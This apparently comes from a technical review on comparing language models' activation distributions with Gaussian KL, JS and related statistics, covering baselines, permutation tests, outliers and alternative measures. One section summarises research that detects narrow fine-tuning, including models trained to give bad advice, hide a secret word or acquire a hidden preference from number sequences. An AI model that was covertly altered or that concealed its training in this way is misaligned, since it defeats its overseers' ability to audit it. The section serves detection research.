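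Dividing by the baseline suits the Fréchet distance, which depends on the units of the activations. KL has no units, and for Gaussians fitted without shrinkage, subtracting the baseline works better when there are many samples. If the models differ only in their means and $d = 4096$, the result after subtraction is on average 4% too high with 100,000 samples and 69% too high with 10,000. No such rule holds after shrinkage, so it is safer to report both the measured value and the baseline.

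Such checks are uncommon in work on activations. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reviewed several methods that detect changes in a model from its internal state and found that none reported comparing the model with itself. Kaplan made this comparison using models' answers to test questions and found no difference, as expected.

### Why shared texts need a lower baseline

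Two identical models run on the same texts give a divergence of exactly zero, whatever the sample count or shrinkage method, because the program fits the same Gaussian twice. A split-half baseline compares two halves of one model's data. The halves contain different texts, so their divergence is almost never zero, and the baseline is too high for models run on the same texts.

Suppose two models have the same distribution, and each principal component of one model's activation has correlation 0.99 with the same component in the other. With $d = 4096$, 100,000 independent texts and no shrinkage, the expected KL is about 2 nats if both models are run on the same texts, compared with 88 if they are run on separate texts. A real difference of 10 nats would be easy to detect with the same texts but would look like noise with separate ones.

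The same effect appears in simpler comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that when two models' benchmark scores are positively correlated, accounting for the shared questions gives a smaller standard error for the difference between them.

The measured divergence between two models is exactly zero only if their computation is identical as well as their weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that copies of one model served by different software could produce quite different distributions of text. Running the base model twice through the whole procedure shows how much of a measured divergence comes from differences in computation.

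### Swapping labels within each text

A permutation test gives the right baseline for shared texts. It reassigns the model labels at random and checks whether the divergence with the true labels stands out:

1. Run both models on the same texts and compute the divergence.
2. For each text, toss a coin. On heads, exchange the two models' activations for that text, all tokens together.
3. Refit both Gaussians, including the shrinkage intensities, and recompute the divergence.
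4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of $w$ times, for example 999, and count the number $b$ of values at least as large as the original.
5. Compute the p-value, $(b+1)/(w+1)$.

If the labels make no difference, a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. The added 1 counts the original labelling, and *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) justifies the formula. Without the added 1, p-values are too low by about $1/w$ and can be zero, according to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016).

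Step 3 has to repeat every choice that depends on the labels. If the analysis projects onto the base model's principal components, each relabelling needs new components computed from the group now labelled "base". Bias corrections are unnecessary because the original and relabelled values have the same bias. *Set-based differential covariance testing for high-throughput data* (2017) makes this point for comparisons of two covariance matrices.

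A test of a Gaussian divergence against chance has to move activations from one model's table to the other's. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows within one model's table to see how similar two unrelated models would look. That shuffle only changes which rows are matched, so it would leave a Gaussian divergence unchanged, because the divergence doesn't depend on the order of the rows.

With $n$ texts there are $2^n$ ways to assign the labels. Zhang, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *A new non-parametric test for multivariate paired data*, treat all of them as equally likely under the hypothesis that the two measurements in each pair are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. They consider ordinary two-sample tests unsuitable for paired data because shuffling all measurements freely between the groups would break up the pairs.

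Exchangeability is a stronger condition than equal distributions. Suppose three words are equally common, and fine-tuning gives the first word the vector that the second had before, the second the third's, and the third the first's. The overall distribution of activations is unchanged, but swapping the model labels reverses this cycle, so the pairs aren't exchangeable. Gaussian KL can't detect this change, so a high p-value doesn't show that the models process each text in the same way.

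A low p-value doesn't show that the measured divergence is accurate, either. In the earlier outlier example, shrinkage turned a true KL of 0.15 nats into about 310. By a rough calculation, the relabelled values would average only about 5 nats, so the test would give the lowest possible p-value. The models do differ, but 310 nats is about 2,000 times too high.

Searching many layers for the largest divergence raises the chance of a false alarm. Gröger and colleagues handle this by applying each shuffle to every layer, taking the maximum across layers, and comparing the original maximum with the maxima from the shuffles. For Gaussian divergences, putting the layers on a common scale first helps, since one noisy layer could otherwise determine every maximum.

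### Shuffling whole texts when the models read different ones

If the two models read different texts, there are no pairs to swap. We can instead pool the texts, assign them at random to two groups of the original sizes, and recompute the divergence, keeping all activations from a text in the same group. The p-value formula is the same.

Keeping the group sizes fixed during relabelling matters when the two models have unequal counts. If model A has 1,430 activations and model B has 370, each relabelling also splits the activations into groups of 1,430 and 370, so the artefact from unequal shrinkage appears in the relabelled divergences too.

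Shuffling individual tokens would give far too many false positives. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts of 500 tokens per sample, with $d = 4096$ and a correlation of 0.1 within texts, a large-sample calculation gives an expected unshrunk KL of about 80 nats between two samples from one model (the effective sample count gave a rougher estimate of 106). After a token shuffle, the expected KL is only about 17 nats, because both groups then contain tokens from nearly every text. The test would therefore almost always classify two samples from the same model as different.

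Statisticians have measured this problem on other data. In the simulations of *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020), tests that ignored clusters rejected a true null hypothesis in up to 14.2% of cases instead of the intended 5%. With permutations that preserved the clusters, the highest rate was 6.4%, which is within simulation error of 5%. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, tested for links between brain anatomy and body size in a dataset with many siblings. Free shuffling produced a few apparently significant links, but all disappeared when the shuffles preserved family structure. In their simulations, this restriction only slightly reduced the power to detect real effects.

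The unit to shuffle is the largest group of related inputs, which may contain more than one text. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each test question and treated the question as the independent unit. Chapters of one book, or prompts made from one template, also belong in the same group.

This test's null hypothesis is that the activations for a text have the same distribution in both groups. The test can therefore reject the hypothesis because the texts differ between groups, even if the models are identical. Randomly assigning texts from one source to the two models prevents this.

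The null hypothesis is also that the two distributions are equal, not just their means. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, explain that a permutation test of equal distributions is exact with any statistic, but that it can fail as a test of equal means. Suppose we compare mean activations along one direction, using one activation per text from 100 texts for model A and 900 for model B. If the true means are equal but the variance is 100 for A and 1 for B, a permutation test at the 5% level rejects about half the time. Rejecting is correct because the distributions differ, but it would be wrong to conclude that the means differ. Using the same number of texts for each model largely removes this problem for means.

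### Recomputing at several sample counts

Sampling error falls as $n$ grows, while a real difference remains. One can therefore compute the divergence on random subsets of the texts, for example an eighth, a quarter, half and all of them, and plot it against subset size. The plot shows whether the value still depends on the amount of data, but it isn't a hypothesis test.

This check is needed even when $n$ is the same for every model. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that the bias of the Fréchet distance between real and generated images depends on the model that generated them, so a model can score better just because its bias is smaller. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites an exactly Gaussian example with 2,048 dimensions in which the distance estimated from 50,000 samples consistently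 ranks two distributions in the wrong order.

Chong and Forsyth use extrapolation to estimate the distance that unlimited data would give. *ArtFID* (2022) describes their method as computing the distance at several sample counts $M$, fitting a straight line to the results as a function of $1/M$, and taking the line's value at $1/M = 0$. For unshrunk KL this is only approximate. Two sets of samples from the same Gaussian with $d = 4096$ have an expected KL of 183 nats at 50,000 samples each and 88 at 100,000 each. A line through these points gives about $-8$ nats at $1/M = 0$, where the correct value is 0. Fitting the line against $1/(M-d-2)$ instead makes it almost exact for Gaussian data.

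Shrinkage can instead make the estimated divergence rise with the sample size $n$. Suppose that $d = 100$, model A has variance 1.8 in the first 50 coordinates and 0.2 in the rest, and model B has the reverse. The true KL is 178 nats. Shrinking the true covariances with the optimal intensities for each $n$, which leaves out sampling noise, gives 4 nats at $n = 50$, about 90 at 1,000 and 163 at 10,000. A straight-line extrapolation is therefore unreliable after shrinkage. If the estimate is still rising or falling at the largest $n$, there is too little data to determine the size of the divergence.

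### What to report

Missing details are common with related measures. *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* (2023) found that papers introducing music generators typically didn't disclose their sample size, even though the distance they reported changes with it. For a Gaussian divergence between two models, a reader needs to know:

- the layer, and the point within it where the activations come from
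- the token positions, and whether the analysis averaged over them
- the source of the texts, and whether both models read the same ones
- the hidden dimension $d$, the number of activations $n$ from each model, and the number of independent texts
- any scaling, alignment or projection of the activations
- the covariance estimator, and the shrinkage intensity $\rho$ for each model
- the direction of KL, or the formula for the JS variant
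- the baseline, how it was computed, and the p-value with the number of relabellings

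## Where the Gaussian assumption misleads

Even with unlimited samples, Gaussian KL measures only the divergence between the two fitted Gaussians. The KL between the activation distributions can be higher or lower than this value.

### Errors in both directions

Suppose that along one direction, model A's activations follow an equal mixture of two Gaussians, centered at $-0.99$ and $0.99$, each with variance 0.0199. The mixture has mean 0 and variance 1. If model B's activations follow a standard Gaussian, the Gaussian KL is zero, but the true KL(A‖B) is 1.27 nats. Narrowing the peaks while keeping the overall variance at 1 would raise the true KL without limit, but the Gaussian KL would stay at zero.

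The Gaussian assumption can also overestimate the divergence. Let model A's activations follow a standard Gaussian, and let model B's be the same except that 0.1% of values come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 100. These values raise B's variance from 1 to about 11, which gives a Gaussian KL(A‖B) of 0.74 nats. This is more than 700 times the true KL, which is at most about 0.001 nats because B's density is everywhere at least 0.999 times A's, so the log-ratio never exceeds $-\ln 0.999$.

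Swapping the models in this example turns the overestimate into an underestimate. The Gaussian KL(B‖A) is 3.80 nats and the true one is 4.99. The reason becomes clear if we write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the true densities and $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the Gaussians with the same means and covariances:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_A\,\|\,p_B) = \mathrm{KL}(g_A\,\|\,g_B) + \mathrm{KL}(p_A\,\|\,g_A) - \text{average over } p_A \text{ of } \ln\frac{p_B(x)}{g_B(x)} .$$

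The second term on the right is never negative. The last term is zero when the second model's activations are Gaussian, so Gaussian KL can't overestimate the true KL then. It can do so only if the second model's true density fits the first model's activations better than the fitted Gaussian does, as in the example with rare large values.

If the two models have identical distributions, the last two terms cancel, whatever the shape. The distributions of a base model and its fine-tuned version probably have similar shapes, so much of the error may cancel for them too. But the example with 0.1% outliers also compares two nearly identical distributions, so similarity alone doesn't guarantee an accurate result.

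### What histograms can show

In January 2023, Conjecture plotted histograms of the values in GPT-2 medium's residual stream across a sequence of tokens and described them as nearly Gaussian with extreme outliers. They attributed the shape partly to the central limit theorem, which makes sums of many weakly related contributions approximately Gaussian. But Gaussian KL depends on how activations vary from one input to the next, and these histograms pool all the coordinates, which mixes that variation with fixed differences between coordinates.

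Pooling coordinates can produce heavy tails even if every coordinate is exactly Gaussian. If half the coordinates have variance 1.8 and half have variance 0.2, all with mean zero, the kurtosis of the pooled values (the fourth moment divided by the squared variance) is 4.92, compared with 3 for a Gaussian and 4.2 for the logistic distribution, a common heavier-tailed alternative. A logistic curve may therefore fit a pooled histogram better than a Gaussian although no single coordinate has heavy tails. A coordinate that stays near 20 adds a small separate peak to the histogram. Pooling can also hide real departures from a Gaussian, since coordinates with two peaks in different places can blend into one smooth bell curve.

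*Sliding Networks* (2026) examines the spread of values within each single vector, so it combines coordinates but doesn't pool across texts, positions or layers. In the first block of one trained model, the residual stream was close to Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of $-0.12$. The inputs to the nonlinear step inside the same block had excess kurtosis from 29 to 79. A finding about the residual stream therefore doesn't carry over to activations from inside a layer.

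Other work looks at coordinates one at a time. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) collected each neuron's activations on texts about a single concept and found an average skewness near 0 and kurtosis near 3, the values for a Gaussian. *Expected Attention* (2025) also found that hidden states were mostly single-peaked and roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers.

*RDQ* (2026) reports that 27 of 32 layers of Llama-3-8B failed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of a Gaussian. One layer's distribution had two peaks. But the p-values don't show how far the layers depart from a Gaussian, because with enough data the test rejects even tiny departures. The paper also lists six layers that passed, although 27 failures would leave only five.

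Even if every coordinate is Gaussian, the joint distribution may not be. Let $x$ be a standard Gaussian value, and let $y$ equal $x$ or $-x$ with equal probability. Both coordinates are Gaussian and their correlation is zero, but every point lies on one of two crossing lines. If a second model has two independent standard Gaussian coordinates, the means and covariances match and the Gaussian KL is zero. The true KL is infinite in both directions, and the true JS is $\ln 2$, its maximum.

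The lengths of activation vectors give a simple check on whether the activations are jointly Gaussian. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) fitted a Gaussian to each image class in the features of several vision networks, with one covariance shared by all classes. They compared the lengths of the real feature vectors with the lengths of vectors drawn from these Gaussians. In SwinV2-B, the real lengths varied much more than the simulated ones. In a vision transformer trained with a different recipe, augreg, the real lengths were roughly as the Gaussian model predicted.

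For a language model with a steep spectrum, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a better check than raw length, because raw length depends mostly on a few high-variance directions. If the activations are Gaussian with known mean and covariance, the squared distance has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. At $d = 4096$, about 95% of activations should fall between 3,915 and 4,277. A much wider spread on held-out texts indicates that the Gaussian fits poorly, if there are enough samples to estimate the covariance well.

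Some theoretical work supports the Gaussian assumption, but under restrictive conditions. In *Reachability and Asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer Dynamics*, Alcalde, Ji and Zuazua (2026) prove that a simplified transformer with infinitely many tokens and no nonlinear feed-forward step turns Gaussian inputs into Gaussian outputs. They also tested two real networks, the language model ModernBERT (22 layers) and the image model Tiny-DeiT (12 layers). For each layer, they measured the distance between the activations and a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, using 20 batches of 8,192 tokens. The distance was comparatively small in early and intermediate layers but increased in deeper ones.

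However, the inputs in this experiment were random Gaussian vectors instead of text or images, so it shows how well the networks preserve an existing Gaussian shape. Real text starts from a finite set of token vectors, whose distribution isn't Gaussian. Alcalde and colleagues also point out that their proof doesn't extend to mixtures of Gaussians.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

The nearly constant outlier dimensions of GPT-2 small mostly affect the mean, so a Gaussian can represent them well. *Massive activations*, which are extreme values that appear at only a few tokens, are a more serious problem because they greatly increase the variance of the coordinates they occupy.

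*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studied massive activations in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add extreme values to a few coordinates, the residual stream carries them through the middle layers, and late blocks cancel them. The affected coordinates rise together in almost fixed proportions. Massive activations occur mainly at the first token of a text and at some delimiters, such as full stops and newlines. In each of seven models, at least 98.4% of the vocabulary produced them when placed first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces them to the feed-forward part of a layer and reports activations hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens.

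Suppose each text has 500 tokens, and in one coordinate the ordinary tokens have mean 0 and variance 1, while the first token has a value near 1,000. The first token makes up 0.2% of the data but raises the variance to about 2,000. If fine-tuning shifts the ordinary tokens by one standard deviation, the true KL is about 0.5 nats, but the Gaussian KL is only about 0.00025 nats because it divides the squared shift by the inflated variance.

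The same coordinate can also produce a spurious difference. If the program keeps the first token for model A and drops it for an identical model B, the Gaussian KL(B‖A) is 3.3 nats, while the true KL is 0.002. This mismatch can happen by accident if the two models' software handles the start-of-text marker differently. When there are few samples, massive activations also distort the shrinkage of every other direction, as in the earlier outlier example.

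The size of the problem depends on the model and the tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maximum activations around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large activations in their middle layers, one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers. Llama-3-8B had maximum activations of only 30 to 40 and needed hundreds of components. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues, who found massive activations in Llama-3-8B for nearly every possible first token. A likely explanation is that *Model Internal Sleuthing* analysed only words, while Llama texts usually begin with a special marker, which would then carry the extreme values.

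Training choices can also greatly change the size of massive activations with little effect on how well a model predicts text. Sun and colleagues trained a series of models with 7 billion parameters, changing one setting at a time. Removing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, while adding a normalisation step after each block reduced it to 520. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.1 for the baseline model, 10.4 without weight decay and 9.8 with the added normalisation.

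Other changes to the architecture don't remove massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate channel for their output, to test whether massive activations arise because the residual stream has too many roles. The models developed the same outliers in the new channel.

### When activations form clusters

Texts on different subjects can produce separate clusters of activations. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), Doimo, Serra and colleagues looked for such clusters by counting peaks in the density of activations. They ran several models on 9,181 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and took the activation of the last token of each prompt, after the normalisation step that begins each layer. They estimated the density around each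 activation from the distance to its 16th nearest neighbour, then merged any peaks whose separation could be due to chance.

In the first half of Llama-3-8B, the distribution of activations had 60 to 70 peaks when the prompt included worked examples, and fewer than 40 without examples or after fine-tuning. After layer 16 it had between 10 and 20. With five examples in the prompt, more than 80% of the activations in 75 of layer 4's 77 clusters came from a single subject. The prompts were questions from 57 separate subjects, which favours clustering, so these counts may not apply to ordinary text. But they show that a single Gaussian can describe activations poorly even at one token position.

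In late layers, the fine-tuned model's activations also grouped more clearly by answer letter than those of the base model with examples in its prompt. A covariance matrix captures some of this difference, because moving clusters apart increases the variance between them, but it doesn't show whether the activations form separate groups or one continuous cloud.

Gaussian KL can also understate a simple shift when the activations form clusters. Suppose both models have two equal clusters along one direction, each with variance 1. In model A the clusters are centred at $-10$ and $10$, and in model B both centres are one unit higher. The true KL is about 0.5 nats, because each cluster has moved by one of its standard deviations. But the total variance is 101, so the Gaussian KL is 0.005 nats, about 100 times too low.

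### Dropping tokens and normalising length

Leaving out the first token of each text removes most massive activations, but not those at delimiters. It also discards one of the early positions that are most informative about narrow fine-tuning. Computing a separate divergence for the first few positions keeps this information and prevents those positions from determining the result for other tokens.

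Another option is to drop any token whose largest coordinate exceeds some threshold. If both models are run on the same texts, a token that exceeds the threshold in either model should be dropped from both samples. Otherwise the samples would contain different tokens, which alone could produce a divergence.

Dividing each activation by its length removes heavy tails caused by differences in length. Müller and Hein tested this on 44 image networks, using the Mahalanobis distance to detect unusual images. Normalisation improved detection consistently, brought the features closer to a Gaussian, and made the class covariances more alike. A score for how much the covariances differed fell from 0.26 to 0.12 in SwinV2-B but stayed at 0.05 in the augreg transformer, whose features were already close to Gaussian.

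There is also a good reason to normalise language model activations. Sun and colleagues describe how Llama-style models divide the activation by its length before each attention and feed-forward block, so these blocks never receive the length directly. But the residual stream carries the unnormalised vector, whose length determines how much the next block's output can change its direction. If fine-tuning doubled every activation at some layer, a comparison of normalised activations would show no difference.

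Normalisation doesn't fully solve the problem of massive activations either. Sun and colleagues found that, after normalisation, tokens with massive activations collapse to almost the same vector, so the heavy tail becomes a small, tight cluster. In the example with a first-token value of 1,000, suppose $d = 4096$ and every other coordinate has variance 1. The affected coordinate then has about 2,000 times the variance of any other before normalisation, and still has about nine times as much afterwards. It is therefore better to separate these tokens before normalising the rest.

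### One Gaussian per group

If clusters correspond to known groups, such as topics or types of token, we can fit a separate Gaussian to each group. When both models read the same texts, the share $\pi_c$ of activations in group $c$ is the same for both, and we can average the divergences within groups:

$$\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_A(x\,|\,c)\,\|\,p_B(x\,|\,c)\big).$$

This average is never below the true KL between the unlabelled activations, for the same reason that projection can't increase KL. In the example of two shifted clusters, it gives the correct value of 0.5 nats. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* offers some support for this approach, because it analysed each concept separately and found neurons with near-Gaussian activations. This doesn't establish that the joint distribution within a concept is Gaussian.

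The main drawback is the amount of data required. With 57 subjects and $d = 4096$, each model needs about 480 million parameters instead of 8.4 million. For two samples from separate texts, the expected error also rises about 57-fold, so reducing it to 1 nat would take about 480 million independent activations.

If all groups within a model share one covariance, only that covariance and 57 means need to be estimated. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses this design for image classes, after normalising the features. The design assumes that all groups have the same spread, which Müller and Hein found to be a poor assumption for some networks before normalisation.

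*From Directions to Regions* (2026) learns the groups by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to language model activations. Each component has a small set of directions of variation, which requires far fewer parameters than a full covariance. But the KL between two mixtures has no general closed form, so it has to be estimated by sampling. The fit also depends on the chosen number of components. Müller and Hein note that attempts to use Gaussian mixtures to detect unusual inputs in existing ImageNet-scale networks had so far been unsuccessful.

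### Measures without the Gaussian assumption

*Kernel two-sample tests* compare the similarity of activations within each model with the similarity between models. The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), one of the two distances that Alcalde and colleagues used:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] .$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent activations from model A, $y$ and $y'$ come from model B, and $k$ is a similarity function. A common choice is $k(x,y) = e^{-|x-y|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, where the user chooses the width $\sigma$. With this function and unlimited data, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. The label permutations described earlier give a p-value.

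The kernel width strongly affects what the test can detect. For the two-peaked distribution and the standard Gaussian, the squared MMD is 0.038 with a width of 1 but about $6\times10^{-9}$ with a width of 10. MMD also depends on the scale of the coordinates. Directions with large variance dominate the distance between activations, so MMD can miss a small shift in a low-variance direction that KL would detect. Its value isn't in nats and can't be read directly as an amount of information.

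*Trained classifiers* give a result in nats. We train a classifier to estimate the probability $c(x)$ that an activation came from model A, using equal numbers from each model, and test it on new texts. Then

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_A,p_B) \ \geq\ \ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}[\ln c(x)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{B}[\ln(1-c(x))] .$$

This lower bound holds, apart from sampling error, for any classifier, including the one built from two fitted Gaussians in the discussion of JS. A more flexible classifier can detect differences that the Gaussians miss. In the two-peaked example, the best classifier based on a linear or quadratic function of $x$ gives a bound of zero, but a small neural network could learn where the peaks are.

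A low value is harder to interpret than a high one, because the classifier may be too simple or have too little training data. Like true JS, the bound saturates at $\ln 2$. When the models read the same texts, both activations for a text should go in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise the classifier can memorise one model's activation during training and assign the other model's near-copy to the wrong source.

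*Nearest-neighbour estimates* approximate KL itself without fitting a density. Suppose we have $n$ activations from each model. For each activation from A, let $r_A$ be the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among A's other activations, and $r_B$ the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among B's. A short distance means a high density. The volume of a ball grows with the $d$-th power of its radius, so the estimate is

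$$\mathrm{KL}(p_A\,\|\,p_B) \approx d \times \text{average of } \ln\frac{r_B}{r_A} + \ln\frac{n}{n-1} .$$

The factor $d$ makes this estimate very unstable for full activations. At $d = 4096$, a 1% error in the typical ratio of distances changes the result by 41 nats. Doimo and colleagues reduce a similar problem by using the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of directions in which the data vary locally. In Llama-3-8B, the intrinsic dimension peaked at 14 to 21 in the middle layers. Using 20 instead of 4096 would reduce the effect of a 1% error to 0.2 nats. This substitution assumes that both models' activations lie on the same low-dimensional surface. If the surfaces differ, the true KL can be infinite while the estimate stays finite.

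Running both models on the same texts reduces the noise in Gaussian KL but can distort the nearest-neighbour estimate. If the models are nearly identical, the nearest neighbour of an activation from A is often B's activation for the same token. This makes $r_B$ much too small, and the estimate can be strongly negative. Tokens from the same text can cause the opposite error by making $r_A$ too small. Using separate texts for the two models and excluding neighbours from the same text avoids both errors.

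## What comparisons of real models have found

Studies of real networks have measured how far the mean activation moves, how the covariance or its spectrum changes, and whether such changes affect the output. The studies discussed here use simpler summaries than a Gaussian KL or JS divergence with shrinkage, so they give some idea of which parts of the calculation are informative but don't test its accuracy as a whole.

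### What a shift of the mean can reveal

The best evidence concerns the mean. When two models are run on the same texts, the average difference between their activations equals the difference between their mean activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, measured this average difference, which is the mean shift $\delta$ that enters Gaussian KL. The paper covered 33 fine-tuned versions of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty versions had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a game, and one had learned to like cats from training on number sequences.

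They interpreted each shift in two main ways. They inserted the vector into a model as it processed a short artificial prompt, and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. They also added a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model wrote. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the shift on unrelated web text produced tokens such as "stocks" and "investments". At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data.

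A GPT-5 agent that had these results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. Other language models graded the answers, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that this adds some noise.

Gaussian KL would reduce each of these shifts to a single number that doesn't indicate a topic such as cats or stocks. A single number also can't separate the effects of successive training stages. Minder and colleagues also compared the original base model, before any chat training, with a chat model that had later learned false facts. The difference now included the effects of both stages, but the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. The shift itself is therefore worth keeping alongside any divergence.

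Estimating a mean also takes far less data than estimating a covariance. With $d = 4096$ and 10,000 separate texts per model, sampling noise in the two means adds about 0.4 nats to the KL if we know the covariance, compared with 1,420 nats if we also have to estimate both covariances.

If the software starts every text with the same marker, a model that reads from left to right always produces the same activation at the first token position. The covariance there is zero, so the Gaussian has no density and the KL formula is undefined, but the difference between the two models' means is still easy to measure.

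### Drift of the mean under different training methods

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared four fine-tuning methods by the distance between the means before and after fine-tuning on each of twelve benchmarks. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B on about 25,000 mathematics problems. The methods were ordinary fine-tuning, two that reweight the training signal, and a new one that penalises changes to the leading singular directions of each weight matrix.

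In Qwen2.5-3B, the new method was among those that moved the mean least from the original. Other methods often moved it farther, especially Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), one of the reweighting methods. The pattern was similar but less uniform in the other two models.

The paper plots these results on the first two principal components of all the models' activations. Differences between prompts probably account for much of the variance in those components, so a shift in a low-variance direction may not appear. The paper also defines a distance in the full activation space, but this distance is Euclidean and gives little weight to a small shift, however unusual the shift is for the model. Because it needs no covariance estimate, it can be used with very few prompts. The AIME24 mathematics benchmark, for example, has only 30 problems, so a covariance fitted to one vector per problem would have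 at most 29 nonzero eigenvalues.

The drift of the mean doesn't match the loss of ability in any simple way. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, the original Qwen2.5-3B answered 47.3% of questions correctly on average. DFT often moved the mean farthest, yet it lost the least accuracy, 3.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the new method and 6.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. But DFT did worst when a question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct. The methods rank differently on these two measures, so the distance between means can't match both rankings.

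### A distance that needs no matrix inverse

The *Fréchet distance* between two Gaussians, also called the 2-Wasserstein distance, includes the covariance but never inverts it. Dandapanthula, Podkopaev and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures*, give the standard formula, which in the present notation is

$$W^2(A,B) = |\mu_A-\mu_B|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_A+\Sigma_B-2\left(\Sigma_A^{1/2}\Sigma_B\Sigma_A^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right).$$

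$W^2$ is the smallest average squared distance within pairs that can be achieved by pairing each activation from A with one from B. Some papers report $W^2$ and others report the distance itself, $W$. When the two covariances share their principal directions, the trace is the sum over those directions of the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

The formula can be computed without shrinkage from fewer samples than dimensions, because a matrix with zero eigenvalues still has a square root, but the result is inaccurate. Suppose we draw two separate samples of 1,000 activations from one Gaussian with $d = 4096$ and every variance equal to 1. The true distance is zero, but the estimated $W^2$ averages more than 4,100, which exceeds the total variance of the activations. The two samples vary along largely different directions, and $W^2$ includes the squared distance needed to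 move the activations from one set of directions to the other.

The Fréchet distance counts a mean shift by its length, whereas KL counts it relative to the variance in that direction. In the earlier two-coordinate example, a mean shift of 0.2 added 0.5 nats to KL(A‖B) in the low-variance coordinate and 0.02 in the other, but it adds 0.04 to $W^2$ in either coordinate. The Fréchet distance is therefore less sensitive than KL to errors in small variances, but it is also less sensitive to real changes in low-variance directions.

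### Comparing spectra without directions

For their experiment on language models, Dandapanthula and colleagues used a different quantity, the *inner-product Gromov-Wasserstein distance*. It doesn't require shared coordinates or even equal dimensions. Instead of bringing paired activations close together, it looks for a pairing that preserves inner products: the inner product of any two activations from A should be close to that of their partners from B. For Gaussians with zero mean, the result is simply the Euclidean distance between the two sorted lists of eigenvalues,

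$$\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\lambda_i^A-\lambda_i^B\right)^2}.$$

One study compared the language model BERT with 23 models trained to imitate it, with widths from 128 to BERT's own 768, using 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news articles. The measure it used has no general closed form when the means are included, so the study kept the means and computed upper and lower bounds. The gap between the bounds was at most 3.65% of the upper bound. Some of the smaller models preserved BERT's distribution almost as well as the larger ones.

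The results agreed only partly with linear CKA, which compares activations matched by input. On the reviews, models closer to BERT by the new distance tended to have higher CKA, with a correlation of $-0.50$. On the news articles the correlation was $-0.20$, which could easily be chance with 23 models. Some disagreement is expected because the new distance ignores which activation came from which text. The narrow bounds apply only to the fitted Gaussians, and the check on the Gaussian shape covered only the first two principal components.

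This experiment would have been a poor setting for Gaussian KL. With 1,000 separate texts per sample and $d = 768$, the expected unshrunk KL between two samples from one model is about 1,290 nats. Comparing sorted eigenvalues avoids most of this error. When two samples have the same size and come from the same Gaussian, their eigenvalues have nearly the same errors, which largely cancel. The comparison doesn't use the principal directions, whose errors differ between samples.

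Sorted eigenvalues can still carry information about the input. Dandapanthula and colleagues built 120 artificial users, each from 400 texts drawn from scientific papers, news or film reviews. Grouping the users by the spectra of their text embeddings recovered the three categories perfectly in ten repetitions. Grouping them by their means did too, so this test doesn't show that the spectrum adds information beyond the mean.

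JS can also compare spectra. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, divide each eigenvalue by the total variance, so that the list sums to 1, and treat it as a probability distribution over ranks. They then compute

$$\mathrm{JS}_{\text{spectrum}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{2p_i}{p_i+q_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{2q_i}{p_i+q_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the $i$-th largest normalised eigenvalues. This is an exact and bounded JS, but it isn't the JS divergence between the activation distributions or their fitted Gaussians. It ignores the means, the principal directions and the total variance. In the earlier rotation example, where the KL is 3.56 nats, the spectrum JS is zero.

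Jha and Reagen used the measure to compare activations before and after the nonlinear step of each feed-forward block within one model, rather than to compare two models. In a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on Python code, the nonlinearity spread the variance over more directions, and the JS values were highest in a band of neighbouring layers. The measure ignores which directions hold the variance, which suits their study because they wanted to know how evenly the variance is spread.

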